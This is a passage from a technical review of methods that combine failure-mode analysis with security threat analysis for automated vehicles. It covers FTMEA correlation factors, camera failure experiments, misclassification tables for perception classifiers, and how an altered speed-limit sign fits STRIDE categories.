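Armato and colleagues express this kind of help as a correlation factor between −1 and 1. A positive factor means that a measure from one field helps the other, and a negative factor means that it gets in the way. A lock might, for example, delay a repair routine that rewrites a corrupted register. If ΣC is the sum of the factors for all measures that affect a row, the corrected ratings are:

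O_corr = floor(O − O × ΣC)

D_corr = floor(D − D × ΣC)

RPN = S × O_corr × D_corr

"Floor" means rounding down to a whole number. The sum for occurrence (O) covers preventive measures, and the sum for detection (D) covers measures that detect a problem. Results below 1 become 1, and results above 10 become 10, so both ratings stay on the usual FMEA scale. Severity (S) does not change.

The numbers below are illustrative, not taken from the paper. A row with severity 9, occurrence 3 and detection 8 has a risk priority number of 216 before any correction. If the factors for detection add up to 0.5, the detection rating falls from 8 to 4 and the risk priority number halves to 108.

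| Sum of factors for detection | Before rounding and limits | Corrected detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 216 |
| 0.01 | 7.92 | 7 | 189 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 108 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 27 |
| −0.1 | 8.8 | 8 | 216 |
| −0.5 | 12 | 10 | 270 |

The rounding deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. A sum of 0.01 is almost no help, yet it cuts the total by an eighth. If the detection rating had started at 2, the same 0.01 would have halved the total, because 1.98 rounds down to 1. A harmful interaction of −0.1, however, has no effect. Rounding down always makes the risk look smaller, which is an odd choice for a safety method. Rounding up would be more cautious.

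Adding the factors also overstates detection when measures overlap. Suppose a factor of 0.6 means that a measure detects 60 percent of faults, and two such measures detect the same 60 percent. Their factors add up to 1.2, so the detection rating drops to 1, the best possible, although 40 percent of the faults go undetected. Armato and colleagues introduced the limits because the effects of several measures can add up, but the limits only keep the rating on the scale and do not remove the double counting.

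The correction also inherits the problem of the ordinary risk priority number, since it does arithmetic on ratings that only rank failures.

### Estimating a factor from the circuit

The most direct way to find the factors would be to simulate the chip, inject faults and attacks, and record which measures respond, but this takes a lot of time and computing power. Armato and colleagues instead propose working from the netlist, the complete list of the chip's logic gates and the connections between them.

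To see how closely a failure and an attack are related, the analyst starts at the output where the wrong value appears and traces the wiring backwards to find every gate that can influence it, a set called the cone of influence. The analyst then marks the gates that an attacker could control. The greater the overlap, the higher the factor, which in this case runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for a complete one. If an attacker could control 100 of the 200 gates in a cone, a plain count would give 0.5. According to the paper, the factor should also reflect how critical the shared gates are, but the paper gives no formula for weighing this against their number, so two teams could obtain different factors from the same circuit.

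The formulas use a separate set of factors to describe how the protective measures affect each other. For preventive measures, the analyst can use SCOAP, a program from 1980 that estimates how hard it is to set a point in a circuit from the inputs. A lock makes the register harder to set, and the analyst can compare the circuit with and without the lock to estimate how much protection it adds. For detection measures, the analyst compares the parts of the circuit that each alarm can monitor. If the security alarm monitors much of the same logic as a safety mechanism, it is likely to detect some of the same faults.

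Tracing wires shows which gates could affect an output but not how often they do. For example, an AND gate outputs a 1 only if both inputs are 1. While one input is 0, a fault on the other does not change the gate's output, even though both inputs are in the cone of influence. How often this happens depends on the signals the chip processes in operation, which the netlist does not contain.

### What the lock changed

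The corrections in the case study lowered the risk priority numbers of FM2 and FM3, and Armato and colleagues conclude that the uncorrected analysis had overestimated both risks. FM2's number falls the most because the lock covers it completely. In the illustrative row above, a factor of 1 would reduce the total from 216 to 27. FM3's number falls less because the lock's alarm detects only some faults in the write logic. Failures that the lock does not address keep their scores and so gain priority relative to these two. Armato and colleagues recommend considering additional measures for those failures and expect the lower scores elsewhere to save design effort.

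This result is useful to a chip designer, but it differs from the claim in the paper's abstract that the method uncovers risks hidden by separate analyses. The case discussion describes only reductions. A mistaken reduction is also the more dangerous kind of error, because if a factor is too high, the team may leave out a safety measure it needed.

The corrected table also depends heavily on the lock. A fault that left it permanently open would both expose the register to attackers and remove the extra protection against FM2 and FM3. Each row would still have a low score, because each was scored on the assumption that the lock works. Schmittner and colleagues acknowledged this weakness of FMVEA, which examines one cause at a time.

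The case study treats attacks fairly simply. Armato and colleagues set occurrence to 1, the lowest rating, because the lock is a preventive measure. A row with severity 9 can then score no more than 90, regardless of who the attacker is. FMVEA's attack probability score at least distinguishes a casual hacker from a determined one. The FTMEA paper also suggests a more general approach, which maps chip failure probabilities to the attack feasibility ratings of a TARA and places both in one risk matrix. This puts faults and attacks on the same scale, but only by convention, since the paper offers no data on how often attacks on chips succeed.

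### The claim of empirical validation

Armato and colleagues took all of their case study measurements from the netlist, using a synthesis tool (software that turns a chip design into gates) and their own proprietary scripts. They measured how the circuit is wired, but did not report testing whether the lock's alarm goes off when a fault occurs. Their conclusion leaves comparing these structural estimates with dynamic simulation to future work. The case study therefore does not support their description of the correlation factors as "validated against empirical data from fault/attack injection campaigns", or of the case study itself as empirically validated.

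According to *RESCUE* (2019), an overview of research on chip reliability and security, a typical fault-injection campaign runs hundreds of thousands of gate-level simulations. Such a campaign could test the factor for FM3 fairly directly by injecting many faults into the write logic and counting how many triggered the lock's alarm. If the wiring suggested a factor of 0.4 but the alarm caught only 10 percent of the faults, the corrected score would be much too low.

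The paper also argues for its validity on the grounds that the scores shifted in logical ways that can be traced to the factors. The formulas guarantee such shifts, because any positive factor lowers the score of a row whose rating is above 1, whether or not the factor is right. Traceability is still useful because an auditor can see which assumption lowered a score and question it. That would be easier if other engineers could run the scripts. *RESCUE* also describes a method for checking fault-analysis tools against one another, since a tool can misclassify a fault, and the scripts would be a good candidate for it.

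With more data, analysts could also calculate with probabilities instead of adjusted ratings. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (Li, Liu and Li, 2025) does this for connected vehicles with a copula, a function that combines the probabilities of separate events into a joint probability and makes the dependence between them explicit. Suppose that in a given period a hardware failure has a probability of 0.1 and a successful attack has a probability of 0.2. If they are independent, the probability of both is 0.02. If they are as closely linked as possible, it is 0.1, because every hardware failure then coincides with a successful attack. Ignoring the link could therefore understate the joint probability by a factor of five.

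Li and colleagues show that this joint probability rises as the dependence gets stronger, and that timely security patches reduce it. The model addresses a different question from FTMEA's, since either cause alone can produce a common effect. It also needs realistic values for the attack rates and the strength of the dependence. Li and colleagues assume that an attacker's attempts become more frequent according to a fixed formula, and they test the model in simulation. The result is clearer than an adjusted rating because it is a probability, but so far it depends on assumed attack behaviour.

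### Intrusion modes and vulnerability scores

Engineers were adding attacks to failure tables before FMVEA, and well before FTMEA. In *F(I)MEA-Technique of Web Services Analysis and Dependability Ensuring*, Gorbenko, Kharchenko and colleagues (2006) combined an ordinary FMEA with an "intrusion modes and effects analysis" (IMEA) to study web services, which are programs that other programs use over the internet. They used the FMEA to choose ways to prevent, tolerate and recover from faults, and the IMEA to match intrusions with ways to keep the service running during an attack. Their abstract describes the outcome as a choice of countermeasures and mentions no attack score.

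One of these countermeasures was to build a service from several different components and reconfigure it when one of them fails or comes under attack. This diversity helps against both faults and intrusions, because two different programs are less likely to share a defect. FTMEA would express this shared benefit as a positive correlation factor. Two years later, Babeshko, Kharchenko and Gorbenko (2008) applied the technique to the systems that operators use to supervise industrial plants, in *Applying F(I)MEA-technique for SCADA-based Industrial Control Systems Dependability Assessment and Ensuring*.

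A later version, IMECA, adds criticality to the intrusion table, and security-informed variants extend the approach to autonomous transport. Criticality normally combines severity with frequency, so a team rating an intrusion this way needs a substitute for frequency.

FVMEARA, published by Chemali, Conrard and Bayart in 2020, uses a vulnerability score for this purpose. Chemali (2021), in *Méthodologie orientée sûreté de fonctionnement pour la cybersécurité des systèmes de contrôle-commande*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Lille, sets out what appears to be the same method under a French name. It takes over FMVEA's chain from vulnerability to threat effect and expands STRIDE by dividing tampering into three threat modes, for data sent to actuators, to sensors and to the supervision system. It does not rate the attacker. Chemali assumes that all attackers want to cause as much damage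 as they can, and rates only how easily they could exploit the weakness:

vulnerability score = 20 × AV × AC × Au × E × RL × RC

The first three factors describe how an attacker can reach the system (AV), how complex the attack is (AC) and how many times the attacker has to log in (Au). The other three describe how easy the vulnerability is to exploit in practice (E), whether a fix exists (RL) and how certain it is that the vulnerability is real (RC). They come from an industrial adaptation of CVSS, a common system for rating software vulnerabilities. The score runs from 0 to 10 and replaces a probability in the risk matrix. This is reasonable because a team can look up whether a fix exists but can only guess at an attacker's motives. The score still involves judgement, and Chemali names subjectivity as the main drawback of a fuzzy-logic version.

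The severity of a threat gets a formula of its own:

severity = (safety + security + financial impact) × (1 − D) × (1 − SS) × SZ × TD

Here D is how well the system detects the attack, SS is how far a safety system covers it, SZ is how dangerous the surrounding zone is, and TD is the share of systems affected. Chemali applies the formula to a group of mobile robots that receive commands over a wireless network. An attacker floods the router with false data packets until the robots lose contact, and a robot could then hit a person. The safety impact is 1,000, the security impact 3,750 and the financial impact 10. With no detection and no safety system, the severity is 4,760 (critical). The vulnerability score is 6.8 (medium), and the resulting risk is unacceptable.

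Chemali then adds a second router with different hardware and software, along with a system that detects intrusions and switches between the two routers. This removes the security impact and reduces the severity to 343.4. The risk is still too high, so he adds encryption and stronger authentication, which lower the vulnerability score to 3 and make the risk acceptable. Scoring severity and vulnerability separately helps here by showing which measures limit the damage and which make the attack harder.

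The result depends on a debatable choice of value for the possible injury. The thesis allows values from 1,000 to 10,000 for severe injuries that a person would probably survive. Chemali uses 1,000, so most of the original severity comes from the loss of the network. With 10,000, the original severity would be 13,760, which is in the catastrophic range.

FVMEARA also does little to connect faults and attacks. In the thesis, the two analyses run side by side through most of the 23 steps, and the team aligns them only in step 22. Armato and colleagues also criticise FVMEARA for leaving interdependencies to qualitative comparison or expert judgement. FTMEA has the opposite strengths, as it covers in detail how protective measures interact but includes very little about the attacker.

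### From a register to a road scene

Armato and colleagues do not discuss altered road scenes, so applying their case to perception requires inference. The method should suit attacks that change a stored value, and a perception pipeline contains many of these, such as the calibration used to project LiDAR boxes onto the camera picture. In the earlier example of late fusion, two boxes with an area of 10 each overlapped in an area of 8 and counted as one object. If a wrong calibration value shifted the projected box until the overlap was only 5, the IoU would fall to 5/15, or about 0.33, which is below the threshold of 0.5, and the software would no longer match the boxes. Either a random fault or an unauthorised write could cause this. A lock could help against both kinds of unwanted write, as it does on the sensor chip.

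The tape on the speed limit sign does not change any stored value, so the gain in the camera's register is still correct, the parity check passes, and the lock has no write request to reject. Since neither the lock nor the parity check helps against this attack, both have a correlation factor of 0 and the formulas leave the row's ratings unchanged.

The number of shared gates in the camera chip doesn't measure how dangerous a taped sign is, because the danger comes from how the sign-reading network responds to a particular pattern. One could say the attacker controls part of the circuit, since light from the taped sign determines the signals in it, and the overlap with the cone of influence would then be large. But the overlap would be equally large for a harmless scene, because light from every other sign, pedestrian and shadow affects the same gates.

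The correction formulas might still be useful at a higher level. Armato and colleagues say that teams can apply the analysis to whole designs as well as small parts of a circuit. For example, the check against map data that VDA recommends could help against both dirt and tape, so a team could give it a correlation factor. To estimate the factor, the team would have to test the camera, the sign reader and the map together on dirty and altered signs, because no netlist covers all three.

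## Failure tables for a camera and for an image classifier

A camera is fairly easy to put in a failure table because it is hardware with parts that break. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) reports an FMEA of a vehicle's front camera, then measures how the camera's failures affect software that relies on its images. An image classifier, the software that decides whether an object is a pedestrian or a post, is harder to analyse because it has no parts that wear out and it can give a wrong answer without any fault.

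### A camera in five parts

Ceccarelli and Secci divided the camera into the lens, the body, the Bayer filter, the image sensor and the image signal processor. The Bayer filter is a mosaic of tiny red, green and blue filters, so each point on the sensor records only one colour. The processor fills in the missing colours, reduces noise and corrects flaws that come from the lens. For each part, the researchers asked what could go wrong and what the camera would then put out. They also checked the literature for failures they had missed. Their list has 26 entries, including these:

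| Failure | Part | What happens | Camera output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Lens | Drops settle on the outer glass | Altered image |
| Broken lens | Lens | Jolts or gravel scratch or crack the glass | Altered image |
| No Bayer filter | Bayer filter | The colours are wrong | Altered image |
| Dead pixels | Image sensor | Some points stay black | Altered image |
| No chromatic aberration correction | Processor | Objects keep coloured fringes at their edges | Altered image |
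| No action | Processor | The processor does not respond | No image |

The last column has only two possible values, and neither describes what the car will do. The tables also omit the usual risk ratings because no reference data was available to support credible ones.

Some entries, such as rain, sand and wind, are strictly speaking causes rather than failure modes. Naming rows after causes makes it harder to see which rows belong together. For example, dirt on the lens and dust on the sensor alter the picture in much the same way, and the researchers later tested them as one failure. Naming rows after the change in the picture would also make it easier to add attacks, since paint thrown at a lens and mud from the road can block the same part of the view.

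One entry is close to an attack because it involves a LiDAR's laser, which can damage a camera's sensor and leave bright lines in the picture. Ceccarelli and Secci considered this very rare. They cite experiments in which researchers deliberately blinded cameras with LEDs and lasers, and note that a laser beam may do permanent damage. An FMVEA would list the passing LiDAR as a failure cause and the person with the laser as a threat agent, but the effect on the component could be the same.

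### What damaged pictures do to a detector

Ceccarelli and Secci ran experiments instead of using ratings. They wrote software that applies a failure to a clean picture, for instance by blurring it, blacking out pixels or laying a photograph of a dirty lens over it. They defined 130 settings, including 25 levels of blur and 36 patterns of dirt. They left out failures that produce no picture, failures with no single typical effect, such as heat, and a few that they considered very rare or that did not apply to their pictures.

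The pictures came from KITTI, a public collection of street scenes recorded around Karlsruhe. Six detectors had to find the cars in them. Four used a single camera, and two used a stereo pair, which also gives depth. For the stereo detectors, the researchers damaged the pictures from only one of the two cameras.

Each detector's score is its average precision (AP). Precision is the share of reported cars that are real, and recall is the share of real cars that the detector finds. A detector that reports more doubtful objects gains recall but usually loses precision, so AP averages the precision over 40 levels of recall. A reported box counted as correct only if it overlapped the true one by at least 70 percent. The table shows the lowest and highest AP, in percent, for two of the detectors: ResNet50, which uses one camera, and Disp R-CNN, which uses two.

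| Failure | ResNet50, boxes in the picture | Disp R-CNN, boxes in the picture | Disp R-CNN, boxes in space |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 90 | 58 |
| Dirt | 78–88 | 89–90 | 53–63 |
| Broken lens | 60–87 | 81–90 | 48–58 |
| Rain | 21–87 | 71–90 | 27–58 |
| No chromatic aberration correction | 7–56 | 38–80 | 2–9 |

A single severity rating for rain is hard to choose because ResNet50 worked almost as well as on clean pictures with some patterns of drops and was nearly useless with others. The team could rate the worst case, but splitting the row for rain by how much of the picture the drops cover would be more informative.

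The label "altered image" doesn't show how the coloured fringes in the last row affected detection. In the mildest setting, Disp R-CNN still found most of the cars in the 2D image but could place hardly any of them correctly in 3D space. "Car not detected" would therefore be the wrong component effect, and "car detected in the wrong place" is closer. A planner needs to know where a car is, so this error could lead to different behaviour on the road than a missed car would.

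Dead pixels and banding (faint stripes across the picture) had little effect, lowering scores by about four percentage points at worst. Blur was much more harmful. At a medium level, no detector scored above 60 percent, although a person could still pick out the cars. Engineers who rate such rows of the failure table by looking at sample pictures could therefore be badly wrong. But some of the very low scores came from the test itself, because pictures without demosaicing (the step that fills in the missing colours) were twice as wide and high, and several detectors could not process them properly.

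### From damaged pictures to collisions

Ceccarelli and Secci also gave damaged pictures to a driving program in CARLA, a driving simulator. The program received one small camera picture at a time, along with the car's speed, and chose five points for the car to pass through. A controller turned these points into steering, acceleration and braking. The car had to reach a destination in a town with 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians before time ran out, and a run ended at the first collision. The researchers tested 17 failures and the clean pictures in 150 runs each, for a total of 2,700 runs, or about 80 hours of simulated driving.

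The car had four collisions with clean pictures, five with one dead pixel and six with banding. A black picture, strong blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens gave the worst results. The broken lens result is surprising because the detectors had tolerated most scratches well. The two tests aren't directly comparable, since the driving program used much smaller pictures and was tested with only one scratch pattern. Still, a team that based its severity rating on the detector test would have rated the broken lens too low.

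Some runs succeeded even with a completely black picture, because the road was straight and clear and the car drove forward until it arrived. Most collisions happened in turns, where the damaged picture was too poor for planning a path but often good enough to show a vehicle directly ahead. In a few runs the car stopped to avoid another vehicle and never started again, so it ran out of time without hitting anything. A failure table with one vehicle-level effect per row could list either the collision or the stranded car, but not both.

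These results come closer to showing a vehicle-level effect than most entries in a failure table do. However, the driving program had no separate tracker to keep a record of detected objects and no LiDAR to check the camera against. A vehicle with both might cope better with a scratched lens. The researchers warn that the results depend on the application and do not give one general ranking of the failures.

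### Wrong labels as failure modes

The camera table covers failures only up to the image the camera produces. Extending it through the classifier requires another set of failure modes, and the obvious choice is the classifier's possible misclassifications. Salay, Angus and Czarnecki took this approach in 2019 with classification failure mode effects analysis (CFMEA), a variant of FMEA for automated driving. CFMEA traces a misclassification to the resulting control action and assesses the risk under adversarial attack and different degrees of classifier uncertainty.

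A classifier with n classes can confuse them in n × (n − 1) ways, because mistaking a pedestrian for a post is a different error from mistaking a post for a pedestrian. With ten classes, there are 90 such errors. If the software also has to find the objects, it can miss an object of any class or report one that is not there, which adds another 20 errors.

The team can shorten the list by tracing each error to the control action. If the planner treats cars and vans the same, confusing them does not change the control action, and the team can drop both rows. The list also depends on the choice of classes. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) derives classes from legal rules, safety and the needs of perception, and suggests that accident statistics could later be used to estimate the likelihood and severity of collisions for each class. Such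 figures would be a firmer basis for the severity column than a team's opinion.

The classifier may label a pedestrian standing at the kerb as a post. The planner treats posts as stationary, so the car does not slow down and may hit the pedestrian if she steps into the road. The following ratings are made up and use the ordinary FMEA scales, not CFMEA's own procedure. Severity is 10. In tests, the classifier labels 20 out of 10,000 pedestrians as posts, so the team rates occurrence at 3. Later modules catch some of these errors, for example when the tracker registers that the "post" is moving, so detection is rated 6. The risk priority number is 10 × 3 × 6 = 180.

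Now suppose the team also uses the scores for classes other than the top one. A classifier usually scores every class and reports the highest, so a mislabelled pedestrian may have 70 percent for "post" and 25 percent for "pedestrian". The team programs the planner to treat anything with at least 10 percent for "pedestrian" as a pedestrian. If this catches 15 of the 20 errors, the team might lower the detection rating to 3. The drawback is that the car also slows down for some real posts.

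If an attacker can cause the same error on purpose, the team raises occurrence to 8, because the attacker can repeat it. If the attack also makes the classifier confident that it sees a post, the 10 percent rule never applies and detection stays at 6.

| Condition | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 10 | 3 | 6 | 180 |
| Ordinary driving, planner uses the second-best label | 10 | 3 | 3 | 90 |
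| Attack with a confident wrong label | 10 | 8 | 6 | 480 |

In this example, the new rule halves the accidental risk but leaves the attack risk unchanged. A single row for "pedestrian labelled as post" would not show this difference. The 3 for ordinary driving is based on test results, while the 8 for the attack is only a guess.

The scores may be unreliable even without an attacker. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, point out that a learned model may report 93 percent certainty without a sound statistical basis, and that such models are often too confident about inputs that were rare in training. They list three sources of uncertainty: how well the model fits, how good the input data are, and whether the vehicle is in a situation the model was intended for. A dirty lens mainly affects the second, and a road in a country absent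 from the training data affects the third. A team that relied on low scores to catch errors would need to test the scores in each of these conditions.

Czarnecki and Salay, who co-authored CFMEA, address the same problem in a position paper, *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019). They treat perception as a form of measurement, which should come with a margin of error, and propose using a perception component's uncertainty as a performance measure in safety requirements. This would help with the detection column because the team could require uncertainty estimates of a certain quality instead of hoping that low scores coincide with mistakes.

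Even a complete list of wrong labels omits the object's location. Missing a pedestrian directly ahead is dangerous, while missing one far away may not be. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) builds this distinction into a safety case for perception.

### Guidewords for a wrong picture of the road

A list of classes prompts the team to think about labels, but a perception system can also get positions, speeds and sizes wrong. Safety engineers can look for such errors with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). The technique comes from the chemical industry, where analysts combine guidewords such as "more" and "less" with properties such as the pressure in a pipe, and ask what would happen in each case. Engineers later applied it to computer systems, where data flow from one part to another much as liquids do.

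Molloy and McDermid, of the University of York, adapted HAZOP to perception systems that use machine learning. They illustrate the method on an automated lane-keeping system and apply it to cameras and radar. Once the team has identified the hazards for the whole vehicle, it uses the analysis to look for ways perception could cause them.

The central concept is the "hazardous internal system state", which arises when the system's model of its surroundings, or of its own condition, differs significantly from reality. Small differences don't count, because the model is always slightly late and imprecise. The planner has nothing else to check the model against, so it can make a decision that is correct for the modelled road but wrong for the real one. The Tesla that sped up towards 85 fits this description.

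Molloy and McDermid describe three simple prompts for the whole vehicle. The last column below shows how perception errors from their discussion fit these prompts.

| Prompt | Meaning | Example for the vehicle | Related error in perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | A function is missing when the vehicle needs it | The brake is off while the car stands on a slope, so it rolls | An obstacle is missing from the model, so its place looks free to drive on |
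| Commission | A function acts when it should not | Emergency braking with nothing ahead | The model contains an obstacle that does not exist |
| Incorrect | A function acts in the wrong way | Too little steering for a bend | An object has the wrong label, so the planner predicts the wrong path for it |

Each error can lead to a different accident. If the car brakes for an obstacle that is not there, the driver behind may hit the car. A wrong label can be more subtle, because the car may see an object and still misjudge where the object is going. Molloy and McDermid note that this was one factor in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona.

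Guidewords describe what can be wrong with the output, while STRIDE, the checklist that FMVEA uses for threat modes, covers what an attacker does. The failure caused by the tape on the speed limit sign is easy to find with a guideword. An analyst who asks what happens if the reported speed limit is "incorrect" will find that the car drives too fast. But the guideword doesn't show whether dirt, poor training or a person with tape caused the error, so the team still has to look for causes. Using both lists would cover more than either alone but would take longer.

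HAZOP depends on the imagination of the people doing it, and Molloy and McDermid call the search for hazards a creative process. They also warn that an over-the-air update can change a vehicle's behaviour overnight, so a team may have to repeat the analysis for each new version of the classifier. The car industry still uses HAZOP. VDA's 2025 guide includes it, but the worked example is an app that opens car doors.

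### Does a learned component fail in its own way?

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), by Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, two of whom later co-wrote CFMEA, argued that learned software needs no failure modes of its own. It examined how well that safety standard fits machine learning, including the standard's requirement for analyses such as FMEA. The paper distinguished faults from failures, and accepted that a learned component can have faults that ordinary software lacks, such as a poor training set, an unsuitable network layout or a flaw in the learning algorithm. But according to the paper, these faults can only raise the error rate, and so cause "an incorrect output for some input". Most failures of ordinary software also take this form. The paper concluded that the failure analysis is no different and that the standard's existing advice applies.

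This argument works well for the effect columns. If the sign reader reports 85 instead of 35, the cruise control receives the same number whether the error comes from a neural network or a programmer's typo. A separate failure mode called "neural network error" would add no information about the effect on the car.

An error rate works less well for the occurrence column, because it describes inputs that arrive by chance. Suppose a classifier misreads one sign in 10,000, and 500 cars with this classifier pass a certain sign every day. On average, they will misread it about once in 20 days. An attacker who alters that sign so that the classifier reliably misreads it could cause up to 500 errors a day. If the developers then cut the error rate to one in 100,000, the cars will misread an ordinary sign a tenth as often on average, but the attacker can still cause up to 500 errors a day if the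 new version also misreads the altered sign.

Salay et al. pointed out that an estimated error rate has only a statistical guarantee, that the rate on the road may differ, and that dangerous cases are often rare in the training data. A developer can reduce all three problems with more and better data. None of them involves an attacker who chooses the input. The average error rate over all inputs hardly matters to an attacker, whose success depends on whether a harmful input exists, how hard it is to find, and how well it works on a real road.

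Experiments support the distinction. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) describes neural networks that kept working when researchers added large amounts of random noise to pictures but failed after small, deliberate changes. The paper presents this as a basic feature of classifiers whose inputs have many dimensions.

The more pixels a picture has, the more a test with random noise can overstate a classifier's robustness against an attacker. A picture with 10,000 grey pixels is a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions, one for each pixel. Suppose, as a simplification, that the classifier changes its answer once the picture has moved a certain distance in one particular direction. Random noise spreads over all the dimensions, so typically only about 1/√10,000, or one hundredth, of its size lies in that direction. An attacker can put the whole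 change in that direction and so needs a change only about one hundredth the size. The noise test could therefore make the classifier look about 100 times as robust as it is against an attacker.

The camera study has an example of the same problem. Blacking out 500 random pixels lowered the detectors' scores by at most four points, so a team could justifiably give dead pixels from a worn sensor a low risk rating. But Ceccarelli and Secci cite other work in which changing a few well-chosen pixels made a classifier fail, so the same rating would be wrong if an attacker could choose the pixels.

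The fairest answer to the 2017 argument is that a fault and an attack can share a failure mode but need separate likelihood ratings. FMVEA already allows for this by giving attacks their own rows. Pavlitska and colleagues also use separate rows in their 2026 hazard table. One row covers objects that the network misses in unfamiliar conditions, and its safety goal is reliable detection in varied scenes. The other covers crafted inputs, and its goal is robustness against manipulation. They observe that the same sensitivity to small changes causes accidental failures and makes attacks possible, so reducing it could help with both.

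"Incorrect output" is also too vague because it covers errors with different effects on the car. *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a University of Waterloo thesis, compares two driving models that learn the whole task from camera pictures. When the camera crashes, UniAD detects no objects, while ST-P3 detects objects that do not exist. The first error could make a car drive into an obstacle, and the second could make it brake unnecessarily. The "no image" row in a camera table would therefore need a different component effect for each model.

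Using machine learning for the whole path from sensor to steering also makes the failure table harder to draw up. Salay and his co-authors advised against it because the parts inside such a model emerge during training and can change completely when developers retrain it. A team could write a row for the model's planner and find that the next version has no matching part.

Other researchers have proposed new categories. Smith, Denney and Pai, in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, classify the ways the learned parts of a component can contribute to hazards. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* builds on older lists that sort failures as partial or complete, and as sudden or gradual. These older terms fit a camera better than a classifier. A lens that slowly clouds over fails gradually and partially. A classifier that reads almost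 every sign correctly but always misreads one altered sign is hard to place, because it hasn't deteriorated and its failure is complete for that one sign.

### Looking for the weakness before the failure

The disagreement about failure modes matters less if the team also records the weakness that lets a wrong answer occur. Zeller's *Combining functional safety and SOTIF Analysis using Component Fault and Deficiency Trees* does this with an extended fault tree developed at Siemens. Ordinary component fault trees connect failures to hazards. The extended tree adds the shortcomings of algorithms, so a broken camera and a classifier that performs poorly at dusk can appear as causes of the same hazard. This suits accidents that require both a failure and a shortcoming, such as when a slightly dirty lens that is harmless by day makes the classifier miss pedestrians in poor light.

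A team could start from the list of weaknesses in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023). The paper sorts the problems of deep networks into four groups, which concern the open world in which the vehicle drives, the data, the networks themselves, and how developers test them. One problem is brittleness against adversarial inputs, and the paper suggests that sensor fusion may help. The list excludes networks with an internal memory and tasks with a feedback loop, so it is more useful for a detector that processes one image at a time than for a complete vehicle.

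Developers can also use a failure table earlier, to analyze the development of a model. Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) does this with a process FMEA, a form of the method that carmakers originally designed for manufacturing. The paper divides model development into eleven steps, beginning with requesting and collecting data. For each step, the team lists the purpose, possible failures, their causes, and good practices that reduce the risk. A process FMEA also includes the three usual ratings.

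A row for data collection might have "too few pictures taken at night" as its failure mode and "test drives only during working hours" as its cause. The effect would be a model that misses pedestrians in the dark. Developers can act on this row more easily than on a row for the finished classifier that only lists "pedestrian missed", because they know which pictures to collect. Estimating occurrence also takes less guesswork, since a team can count its night-time pictures.

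The approach is less convincing for attacks. A team could add "no altered signs in the training data" as a failure mode and collect examples, which may help against known alterations. But if sensitivity to adversarial inputs is inherent in the networks, as Pavlitska and colleagues suspect, a team could follow all eleven steps correctly and still produce a classifier that an attacker can mislead.

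None of these tables helps if the team leaves the classifier out of the analysis. Under ISO 26262, a part that receives no safety level is marked QM, for quality management, and needs no special safety measures. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) report in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that engineers have traditionally excluded QM parts from rigorous safety evaluation. They argue that such parts can contribute to dangerous behaviour when they contain AI, even without a fault. A sign reader could plausibly be marked QM as long as it only displays the speed limit on the dashboard. Once the cruise control can adopt that limit, as in the 2016 Teslas, a misread sign can change the car's speed.

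## An altered traffic sign: where the threat mode belongs

One way to test FMVEA on a perception pipeline is to fill in the worksheet for a single altered speed limit sign. The table below is an illustrative example, not taken from a published analysis. In this example, an automated car adopts speed limits from its camera without consulting a driver, and an attacker has altered a 35 sign so that the car's software reads it as 85.

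| Component | Vulnerability | Threat mode | Component effect | Vehicle-level effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | None | None | Accurate picture of the altered sign | None, if the classifier reads the sign correctly |
| Sign classifier | Small changes to a sign can change the answer | Tampering? | Reports 85 instead of 35 | Wrong speed, if the tracker and planner accept the reading |
| Tracker | A repeated error looks like a confirmed reading | None | Keeps 85 as the current limit | Wrong speed lasts longer than one picture |
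| Speed planner | No second source for the limit | None | Sets a target speed of 85 | Car speeds up towards 85 in a 35 zone |

A better camera would only take a sharper picture of the tape. If the team applies the STRIDE checklist to the camera, it will find attacks that don't involve the sign, such as replacing the pictures on their way to the classifier or jamming the link.

The classifier's vulnerability is easy to enter because the 2014 FMVEA paper has a category for software weaknesses. The threat mode is harder to enter, so it has a question mark.

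The tracker receives several readings of the same sign, and they agree because every picture shows the same tape. The planner then follows the limit it receives, as designed. A team that writes rows only for components that fail or are attacked would leave out both the tracker and the planner. It would then have no row for one of the more promising countermeasures, which is to have the planner check the limit against a map or flag a sudden jump from 35 to 85.

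The last column describes the worst case. Tests by Wang and colleagues on commercial cars suggest that many such errors never affect the car's speed.

### Which STRIDE label fits?

Schmittner and colleagues define tampering as applying to data, but the attacker in this example has modified a metal plate. The sign becomes data only when its light reaches the camera's sensor, and nobody alters the data after that.

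Other versions of STRIDE define tampering differently. *Autonomous Vehicle Security* (2024) limits it to data on disks, on networks or in memory, which excludes the sign. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) defines it as modifying something on disk, network, memory "or elsewhere". That definition covers a road sign, but its wording does little to make an analyst think of the road.

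One example is Marques and colleagues' own case study of headlamps that switch from high to low beam when a camera detects an approaching vehicle. One possible harm is that the headlamps stay on low beam at night, and the matching threat is a denial of service against the messages about approaching cars. Marques and colleagues name the Bluetooth connection, the mobile phone connection and the diagnostic socket as possible ways in. A roadside lamp that the camera mistakes for a car could have the same effect without using any of them. The narrow focus is partly deliberate, since the case study is about Bluetooth, but the analysis treats the camera only as a part to protect and not as a way in.

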